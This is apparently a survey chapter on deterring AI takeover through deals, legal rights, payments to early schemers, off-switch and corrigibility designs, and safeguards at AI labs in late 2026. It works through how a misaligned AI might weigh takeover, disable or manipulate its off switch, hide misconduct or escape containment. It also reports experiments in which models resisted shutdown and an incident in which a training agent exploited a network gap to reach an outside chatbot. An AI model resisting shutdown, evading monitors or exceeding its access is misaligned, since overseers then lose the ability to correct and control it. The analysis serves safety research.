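How large a reward humans must offer depends on how quickly extra resources lose value to the AI. Suppose humans offer each of two AIs a guaranteed millionth of the universe's resources. That share gives the first AI 90% of the value it could get from any amount of resources. The second AI values resources in proportion to their amount, so a millionth of them is worth a millionth as much to it as all of them. Either AI could instead attempt a takeover, with an 80% chance of winning everything and a 20% chance of getting nothing.

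On a scale where having everything is worth 100, the gamble is worth 80 to both AIs. The first values the offer at 90 and accepts it, but the second values it at 0.0001 and gambles. Humans would have to offer the second AI more than 80% of the universe for it to accept.

Salamon gives the example of an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe has room for that many, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of getting everything. If that many copies would fill the universe, it prefers the 10% chance. An AI that wants far more copies than the universe can hold may stake everything on a tiny chance that exotic physics gives access to vastly more resources. But owning the whole universe wouldn't make its physics experiments proportionally better, so it too might settle for a modest share.

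Salamon suspects that many possible AI designs have wants that level off. But a real AI's goals depend on its training, and nobody knows how to choose those goals reliably.

The AI also has to believe the promise. In the table below, trust is the probability the AI assigns to humans keeping the promise, and a broken promise is worth nothing to the AI.

| Chance that takeover succeeds | Trust needed by the AI whose wants level off | Share needed by the proportional AI at full trust | Share it needs at 50% trust |
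|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 80% | No share is enough |
| 30% | 33% | 30% | 60% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

An AI that gains little from resources beyond a certain amount can be satisfied with a small reward, but it can be hard to persuade to cooperate. If it estimates a 75% chance of receiving the promised reward and an 80% chance of succeeding at takeover, it would reject even an offer of the whole universe. Raising the offer helps little, because a millionth of the universe already gives the AI most of what it wants.

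Both of Salamon's limits, human unreliability and the middle range of AI power, apply even to an AI that would be satisfied with little. Small promises that humans can keep quickly are easier to believe, but the AI content with a millionth still attacks once its chance of success rises above 90%.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to repeated trade

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law could make promises between humans and AIs more believable. They want governments to let capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. They propose these rights to keep humans safe, so their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve rights.

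Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game between "AIs" and "humans", each treated as a single player. To attack means trying to disempower the other side permanently, so shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack. The first number in each cell is what the AI gets and the second is what humans get:

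| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack and each get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if they left each other alone. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

A first step would be to protect AIs from the worst treatment, for example by forbidding companies to delete them, but a company could still make an AI work almost all the time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that accepts this receives a payoff of 1,500 and humans receive 3,500. The AI prefers that to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. This keeps the peace, but if humans stopped exploiting the AI, it would gain most by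 attacking them.

The arrangement is also fragile. It works only if the AI gets more than 1,000 and humans get more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack brings in 3,999 instead of 5,000, there isn't enough to satisfy both. Every protection also requires humans to give something up, so the AI has reason to expect them to withdraw it later.

Trade can leave both humans and an AI better off. For example, the AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. A court can enforce that contract, but not a contract never to attack, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. The AI also needs property rights to keep what it earns, and the right to sue, without which humans could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

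In the model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have got by attacking at the start.

This calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that accounting for it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed, but it can also limit the total value of trade. If the AI values each exchange at 99.9% of the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000. With one exchange a day, trade beats attacking only if the AI values next year at least 80% as much as this year. These figures are only illustrative, and if each exchange were worth 30, about 11% would be enough. Still, as in Thompson's model, an AI that could double its resources every year might well be too impatient for small gains.

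Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But none of these people were dealing with a partner that might become a thousand times more capable within a few years.

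Even if both sides benefit from trade, each still does better to attack if it expects the other to attack. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, cooperating is the better choice only when the chance that the other side attacks is below 50%. That limit rises to 83% if trade is worth 10,000 and falls to 9% if it is worth 5,100. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would also help with this problem, because granting them would show AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

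### When to grant rights, and whether they would make AIs stronger

Salib and Goldstein think rights matter only for AIs of moderate power. Humans can control weaker ones anyway, and an AI strong enough to win a war with almost no losses has no reason to trade. They would grant rights before AIs reach moderate power, as soon as an AI can use them to its own advantage. Humans could make a weak AI work for nothing and keep all the gains, so sharing them would be a believable sign of good faith.

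Legal rights granted early might be difficult to revoke. Salib and Goldstein reply that if an AI attempted a takeover, humans would probably agree that sharing the world with AIs was no longer safe, and would override those rights. This is plausible, but it weakens the promise, because even a well-behaved AI can't rely on its rights if another AI's misconduct could lead humans to take its property.

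A more serious worry is that an AI could use its earnings to buy computing power, weapons or political influence until it no longer needed to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make a later war worse. But they argue that rights wouldn't make war more likely, because an AI of moderate power without rights would attack as soon as it could.

That follows from the payoffs they chose. Under the takeover condition, granting rights can give an AI a reason to attack. Suppose an AI without rights values cooperation at 10 and has a 5% chance of winning everything, which it values at 100. Attacking is worth 5, so it cooperates. Now suppose rights raise the value of cooperation to 50, but the AI's growing wealth raises its chance of success to 60%. Attacking is now worth 60, so the AI has reason to attack.

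Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights they propose for AIs. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence, and could require them to report what they use computing power for. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves freely or keep their capabilities private. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, even if the violation had not yet caused harm. Fines could deter an AI that has property to lose in a way they can't deter an AI that expects to be shut down.

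Humans could also try to deter an AI from attacking by ensuring that an attack would harm it. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which could hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people. But the AI could disable such a system before it attacks.

### Whether courts and trade would last

Courts can protect an AI's legal rights only if their rulings are enforced. Salib and Goldstein argue that the police, judges and company executives who deal with AIs live under domestic law and mostly follow it. They contrast this with a common view among scholars of international relations, that states obey international law only when it suits them because nobody can enforce it. Without a change in domestic law, a judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract, even if doing so would be sensible.

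This is a good reply for human conduct. Police can force a company to pay an AI, but they can force the AI to pay only if they can seize its assets or switch it off. The law could therefore make human promises more believable without doing the same for the promises of a very strong AI. Owning property also doesn't remove the temptation to break the law. An AI that makes paperclips in its own factory can make more of them if it also secretly steals from its neighbours.

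This account, like Thompson's account of AIs that no government can punish, depends on human work staying valuable. Salib and Goldstein illustrate when it would by imagining an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If the AI is short of computer chips, it may gain by paying people to maintain its servers, because people don't need advanced chips to live. But people do need energy, so if the AI is short of energy, it would do best to take over the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

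One suggestion is that a more capable AI might overcome an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips could again be the limit. But even an AI short of advanced chips may not need people if robots running on cheaper chips can maintain the servers.

If humans and an AI expect trade to end, either side may attack while trade is still profitable. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI that attacks after years of trading gets 5,000 in total, as if it forfeited everything it had earned. A real AI would probably keep its earnings, so it would do best to trade for as long as humans were useful and then attack. Humans who foresaw this would want to attack first, and the AI would want to attack before they did. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation in their model requires a game with no fixed last round.

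### Paying early AIs to reveal their misalignment

A less ambitious proposal is to buy help from misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025, is about AIs that secretly work against their developers but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI might be paid to do any of the following:

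- demonstrate that it is misaligned
- stop sabotaging safety research
- report security flaws
- disclose the signals it uses to collude with other AIs

An early scheming AI has few good alternatives to a deal with humans, because its developer will soon replace it. It could help a later AI take over, but would gain from this only if that AI shared its goals or chose to reward it. It could also try to pass on its goals by interfering with its successor's training. This would be hard, because its developers failed to give it the goals they wanted, and it would have to do better than they did while hiding its work. Humans have an advantage as partners over a later AI because they already exist and can negotiate openly.

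Even an AI that values twice the resources exactly twice as much might accept a deal. Suppose it has a 1% chance of getting everything if it refuses, and its help would cut the risk of a later AI taking over from 30% to 20%. Humans could offer it 2% of the future if they stay in control. Its expected share would rise from 1% to 1.6%, and the humans' share would rise from at most 70% to 78.4%. Both gain at the expense of the later AI, which can't make a competing offer because nobody has built it yet.

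AIs can't currently own property, so Redwood Research suggests that the company donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The foundation would invest most of the money until humans had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would then have to trust mainly the trustees rather than the company. It would also have a reason to want humans to stay in control, since a takeover by another AI could wipe out the foundation's investments.

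*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a follow-up to this work, treats long-term payments as less reliable. Someone could empty an AI's bank account, and few people would defend its property as they would a human's. A company also can't promise a share of the distant future on behalf of humanity, or even its own government. The follow-up therefore recommends quick payments that the AI can verify and humans can't reverse.

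Quick payment works best when humans can immediately check what they are buying, such as a report of a security flaw. They can't check a promise never to attempt a takeover, and an AI that has already been paid in full has less reason to keep it. The deferred payment that Redwood Research describes gives the AI a continuing reason to behave, but only if it believes it will be paid.

Negotiating is risky for the AI. If it admits to being misaligned and then rejects the offer, its developer can retrain it anyway. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests one remedy, which is to tell every AI to negotiate as if it were misaligned, whether or not it is. Humans would then learn nothing from the negotiation unless the AI accepted.

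There may also be little time to make a deal. If AI improves very quickly, a developer may go from a model too weak to be worth paying to one so strong that it would reject anything the developer could offer. The follow-up describes a hypothetical future Claude model that wouldn't cooperate even for $100 billion.

An AI may also doubt that an offer is real, because developers can give it false information or train false beliefs into it. An AI that does AI research may know how hard a piece of evidence would be to fake, and could run experiments to find out. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore raises the possibility of halting some research on implanting false beliefs in AIs. A deal works only if the AI can tell a real offer from a test. This conflicts with other safety work, such as planting flaws to test a critic, which works only if the critic can't recognize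 the test. Developers might get around this by reserving one kind of message for real offers and never using it in tests, but the AI would have to trust them to do so.

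## The off switch

An off switch is the simplest safeguard that humans can install in advance. Unlike a promise of payment, it does not depend on an AI believing what humans tell it. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

An AI clever enough to be dangerous can foresee that people might switch it off. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it has reason to stop them, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An off switch meant to prevent a takeover can therefore give an AI a reason to attempt one.

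*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term *corrigible* for an AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals and doesn't try to deceive them about either.

### When resisting shutdown pays

Saklakov's model of an AI facing humans has four quantities: the reward *r* the AI earns at each step, the probability *p* that humans shut it down at that step, its discount factor γ, and the one-time cost *C* of seizing control. Once the AI has seized control, nobody can switch it off.

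If the AI accepts oversight, it survives each step with probability 1 − *p*, so its future is worth

*r* + γ(1 − *p*)*r* + γ²(1 − *p*)²*r* + … = *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

If it confronts humans, it pays *C*, misses one step's reward and then collects *r* forever:

γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *C*.

With γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, these formulas give the earlier figures of about 50*r* for accepting oversight and 99*r* − *C* for confrontation, so the AI confronts if *C* is below about 49*r*. A less patient AI has less reason to confront humans. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown at each step, it would do so only if *C* were below 3.7*r*. With γ = 0.5, it wouldn't confront them even if *C* were zero and the risk of shutdown at each step were 50%.

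Patience has the opposite effect in Thompson's model, where it makes an AI leave people something to live on. Thompson's AI has already escaped human control and is protecting its income from people, whereas Saklakov's is still trying to escape.

Now drop Saklakov's assumption that a takeover attempt always succeeds. Suppose that it succeeds with probability *q*, and that humans shut the AI down for good if it fails. Confrontation is then worth only *q*γ*r*/(1 − γ) − *C*. The table shows what this does for an AI with γ = 0.99:

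| Risk of shutdown at each step | Value of accepting oversight | Highest cost worth paying for a certain takeover | Chance of success needed if the attempt costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91*r* | 8*r* | 92% |
| 1% | 50*r* | 49*r* | 51% |
| 10% | 9*r* | 90*r* | 9% |

If the risk of shutdown is 1%, an AI that thinks it has less than a 50% chance of winning does better to accept oversight. Another AI that would defend humans could lower its chance below that level. But the more readily humans use the off switch, the more reason the AI has to disable it, and at a 10% risk of shutdown even a desperate attempt is worthwhile for the AI.

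In the model, shutdown is equally likely whatever the AI does. If humans pressed the switch only when they found misconduct, an AI could lower its risk of shutdown by behaving well, and would then have less to gain from fighting. But it could also do so by hiding its misconduct.

Saklakov also finds that if the AI would lose nothing by confronting humans, each side has a reason to strike first, which is the situation Salib and Goldstein want to escape. This situation arises only if humans can tell what the AI's incentives are, and Saklakov notes that working them out may take an impossible amount of computation.

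Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, replies that *p* and *C* wouldn't stay constant. An AI that still depends on human factories for precision parts would lose a great deal by fighting. It could instead cooperate while it builds its own industry in space, perhaps on Mars, where humans would gradually lose the ability to switch it off. Potapov thinks this could take decades to a century. If Potapov is right, an early war is less likely than Saklakov suggests, but humans still end up without a working off switch. Potapov doesn't claim that the AI would treat them well then.

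### Whether an AI would have this motive

Saklakov's misaligned AI cares only about its task. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies his earlier point about agents with several goals to shutdown, since some of those goals could favour obedience. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that something is about to go badly wrong, which matters to an AI that cares even slightly about the result. Thorstad compares this with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. The dog sometimes disobeys, but Thorstad is confident that it won't eat him. Similarly, he accepts that training an AI to do everything people want would be hard, but thinks an AI that falls short of this is still very different from one that causes a catastrophe after people have begged it not to.

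This is a fair objection to the view that the motive to resist follows from intelligence alone. It doesn't help with an AI that is indifferent to people, since the AI learns from their request only that they are about to try to stop it.

Experiments so far don't settle how likely such an AI is. In the study that Thorstad examines most closely, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 managed to keep working in 88–95% of runs. When told to allow the shutdown, o3 resisted in 2% of runs, GPT-5 in none and Grok 4 in 72%. Telling Grok 4 to put shutdown above every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how or why to shut down.

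Much of the resistance therefore looks like confusion about which instruction mattered more. But all these models date from 2025, the task was harmless, and none of the models could have overpowered its developer. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, so researchers needn't rely on one set of maths problems.

Developers can also train models to accept shutdown. *The Veto Variable* argues that AIs have a general reason to resist human override, but it treats corrigibility as the best reply to that argument. It cites Christiano's view that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could plausibly make a model stably corrigible.

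Researchers dispute whether this training would carry over to new situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that a model is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. On that assumption, they can construct new situations in which the model will very probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, arguing that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino garden snake either. That seems right about honest generalisation, but better generalisation doesn't solve the problem of a misaligned AI that accepts shutdown only because it knows it is in training.

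### Making the AI unsure what humans want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to give an AI a reason to keep its off switch working. The AI's only goal is to do what a human wants, but it isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the AI thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the AI instead asks first and leaves the off switch alone, a well-informed human will approve the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than acting at once.

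The AI gains from letting the human switch it off because the human knows something about which plans are bad. If lightning were as likely as the human to switch the AI off, the AI would protect itself from lightning, because lightning is no more likely to interrupt a bad plan than a good one.

An AI that is certain the action is good gets 10 whether it asks or not, so it no longer gains from asking. If there is any chance that the human will stop a good action by mistake, asking makes things worse. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. In the example, asking is then worth 6 − 10*e*, and the AI asks only if *e* is below 40%. The limit falls as the AI becomes more confident:

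| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a human who never errs | Human error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, the AI defers to the human only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an AI sometimes shouldn't defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a superintelligence might come to see every human as the toddler, and on many subjects it would have good evidence for this.

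An AI can be even less likely to defer to a human when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The AI thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer doesn't reflect what she really wants, the AI books without asking. The threshold is so low because missing a hotel she would have liked leaves her 45 worse off on average, while getting one she dislikes leaves her only 5 worse off.

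Neth acknowledges that ignoring Alice is sensible if the AI's beliefs about her are accurate. However, the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. Once humans can make mistakes, designers have to give the AI the right initial beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

Designers could try to keep the AI uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that an AI needs some uncertainty to leave its switch alone when humans aren't perfectly rational. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI with too little confidence in its own judgement is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They add that if the AI can learn about human preferences in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

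The game also assumes that the AI already wants to serve humans, and its uncertainty doesn't help if it is about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that is built to maximise people's "internal satisfaction" but doesn't know what produces it. The AI would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. An AI that wants only paperclips would learn even less that is relevant to its goal from a human reaching for the switch.

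### Compensating the AI for being switched off

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a guard with a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI planning betrayal would normally deal with the guard or the explosives first. But if it valued being blown up as highly as succeeding, it wouldn't bother, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to go wrong. The guard could then still destroy the AI, whether or not it cared about people.

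To produce this indifference, designers give the AI a reward for being shut down, and the size of the reward has to be exactly right. Suppose an AI expects to get 100 if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that humans will press its shutdown button. For a cost of 5, it can either disable the button or press it itself:

| Reward for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
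|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 95 | 55 |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 140 | 120 | 95 | 135 |

An AI disables its off button if the reward for being shut down is too low, and presses it if the reward is too high. If the reward is too high and the AI can't reach the button, it might do something alarming so that humans press it.

A fixed reward won't stay right for long. If the AI wins a lottery and now expects 1,000 from running, a reward of 100 is far too low. Armstrong's method therefore adjusts the reward continually, by adding

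(expected value if nobody presses the button) − (expected value if somebody does).

Soares and colleagues tested this method against five requirements. The AI should:

- shut down when somebody presses the button
- not prevent anyone from pressing it
- not cause anyone to press it
- build only successors and helpers that also obey it
- otherwise pursue its normal goal

An AI with the adjusted reward provably shuts down on command, and it provably won't give up any progress toward its normal goal just to change the odds that someone presses the button. Before the button is pressed, the AI behaves exactly as if nobody will ever press it, which causes two serious problems.

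First, the AI has no reason to keep the switch working. Suppose it is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. It could finish work worth 99 with software that stops on command, or 100 with software that can't be stopped. It chooses the software that can't be stopped, however dangerous that is, because the adjustment compensates it in full if humans press the button and the machines carry on. It would make the same choice when designing another AI, so humans could switch off the original and find that the AI it designed ignores them.

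The second problem is that the AI has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected value is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The adjustment gives the AI the same 10 after tails, so it builds the arm. An AI that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive whenever it got bad news, so that humans would press the button for it.

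Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might solve the second problem, but they saw no easy solution to the first. Armstrong had also warned that a self-improving AI might change its values in ways that defeated the purpose. Even the meaning of "shut down" is unclear for an AI that is halfway through constructing a building, since stopping its machinery instantly could endanger people nearby.

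The five requirements also don't cover other developers' AIs. An AI could meet all five and still protect a peer from shutdown, as models did in the peer-preservation experiments.

### Newer designs and their critics

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements in every situation if the AI can rewrite its own rewards in some of them. Nayebi instead proposes giving the AI five separate scores, in this order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and doing its task well.

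The weights on the scores enforce this order. If an AI loses 200 points for acting without approval and can never gain more than 20 from a task, it will always wait for approval. This works only because the task score is capped. For an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, some opportunity would eventually outweigh any fixed penalty.

Soares and colleagues had already warned against relying on penalties. An AI penalized for deception still has a reason to look for kinds of manipulation that the definition of deception misses. They compared adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Nayebi's truthfulness score has such a gap, because it requires every sentence to be true, and true sentences can badly mislead people.

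Nayebi extends the proof to AIs that create other AIs and to AIs that have learned the scores slightly wrong. Nayebi thinks the remaining problem is the ordinary machine-learning one of teaching the scores accurately, though for a superintelligence that may be most of the difficulty. Nayebi also proves that no general method can tell whether an AI that somebody has tampered with will ever stop being corrigible, but checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

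*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a procedure for making any goal corrigible, so an AI doesn't already have to want to serve humans. The basic version meets every requirement except the one about successors, which an extension addresses. But *The Veto Variable*, published almost a year later, still lists stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem.

Another approach is to build an AI that has no preference about how long it runs. Elliott Thornley proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that agents with fairly ordinary preferences will often accept a loss to prevent or cause a shutdown, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses. Thornley's solution is an agent that has preferences only between futures of the same length. It would rather collect two coins than one in a five-step game, but it has no preference between a two-step game and a five-step game.

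Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds. The agents earned the most reward by choosing each available length equally often and collecting as many coins as possible within it. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad thinks neutral agents are much less useful than ordinary ones. Suppose a game lasts two steps, which is enough time to collect one coin. Pressing a button adds three steps, which lets the agent reach a second coin. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets two coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. Even if the longer game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time.

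In one sense the design is meant to lose those coins, because people worry about agents that always prolong their own operation when they gain by it. But a robot with no preference between recharging its battery and letting it run out would be a poor worker. Developers in close competition would be tempted to leave the safeguard out, especially if their rivals already had.

Conitzer goes further in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) and proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal. The AI would do useful work only because it can't reach the off switch, or because humans promise to shut it down if it does a good job. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson make a similar proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024).

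Conitzer would place the AI inside two sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), one within the other. The outer one is as strong as possible, but the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability is enough to break out of it and reach the off switch. For example, humans could set up a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. If the AI ever gained free access to the internet, it would go there first, because it wants to trigger the switch. Most alarms give a misaligned AI a reason to hide what it can do, but this one does not.

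In 2015, Soares and colleagues raised the obvious worry that an AI unable to reach the switch will threaten people until they press it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this isn't so serious. Conitzer lists several further problems. The AI might blow up the world to ensure its own shutdown. It might also stay running long enough to help other AIs in its position shut down, reasoning that they think as it does and hoping they would do the same for it. Finally, training might fail to give the AI the intended goal, which would defeat this design as it would all the others.

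Conitzer also worries that each time the AI escaped the inner sandbox and switched itself off, its developers would be tempted to strengthen the sandbox slightly and start again, until an AI dangerous enough to worry about could no longer get out that way. And if the AI worked well for years, society might come to depend on it before it reached the switch.

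## Safeguards at the leading laboratories in late 2026

OpenAI has an off switch, called the Control Room, for its research models. Once someone orders a halt, the models' output stops within 35 seconds. The switch acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the Control Room breaks down, the most advanced models stop too. Crashing it would therefore not help a model keep running. The model would have to take over the Control Room or get out of its reach.

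OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes several safeguards, including the Control Room. Anthropic announced its own measures twelve days later. Neither company claims that these measures would contain a superintelligence, but they are the best examples so far of safeguards that developers have installed.

### Containment and review at OpenAI

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises OpenAI's safeguards for models in development. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet rely on alignment training alone to prevent harm. It therefore trains its most advanced models inside three layers of containment, without live internet access, and monitors everything they do. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically. OpenAI also has its strongest models work together to look for a way out of the containment.

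A model passes through three stages, and OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sealed-off computers | Containment and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, internal messages, OpenAI's source code | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers and their systems | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

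The second stage is probably the most important for takeover, because it is when a model first gets access to OpenAI's code and infrastructure, and Cotra's scenario starts inside an AI company. The model has left containment by then, so OpenAI depends more on the model behaving well and on monitors detecting it if it doesn't. Outside testers examine the most capable models before public release, but possibly after staff have begun using them.

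OpenAI also wants to develop *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

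OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) attributes the first changes to the July attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks. It also put its largest planned run on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

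In another incident, on 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks in two independent layers.

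*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides staying in control into sensing, deciding and intervening. In September the sensing was fairly quick, and most of the delay came afterwards. A 35-second halt speeds up the intervention but not the decision to order it. Automatic stopping removes that decision when a model reaches the internet, an event that is easy to define. Stopping a model that might be sabotaging research would be harder to automate, because somebody has to judge whether the work is sabotage or just bad.

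California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that month. Lawsuits give companies a reason to prevent harm, but mainly harm after which courts could still award damages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that regulation is also needed.

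### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks is meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

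Anthropic is delaying one training run by six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure is so small largely because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, suspects the estimate is slightly too low.

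The delay still gives Anthropic six more weeks to secure its computers before the new model's weights exist, which helps if the main worry is theft. It helps much less if researchers need more time before AI becomes dangerous, since they gain only the two or three days.

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making later models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland gives median estimates for both, assuming that developers keep to the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

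| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Waiting has a limited effect because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock compare this with Amodei's own argument in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. These figures come from an uncertain model of something that has never happened, but the delay from a 14-day wait would have to be about ten times the estimate to reach a year.

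In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver should stop. Amodei replies to such critics that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

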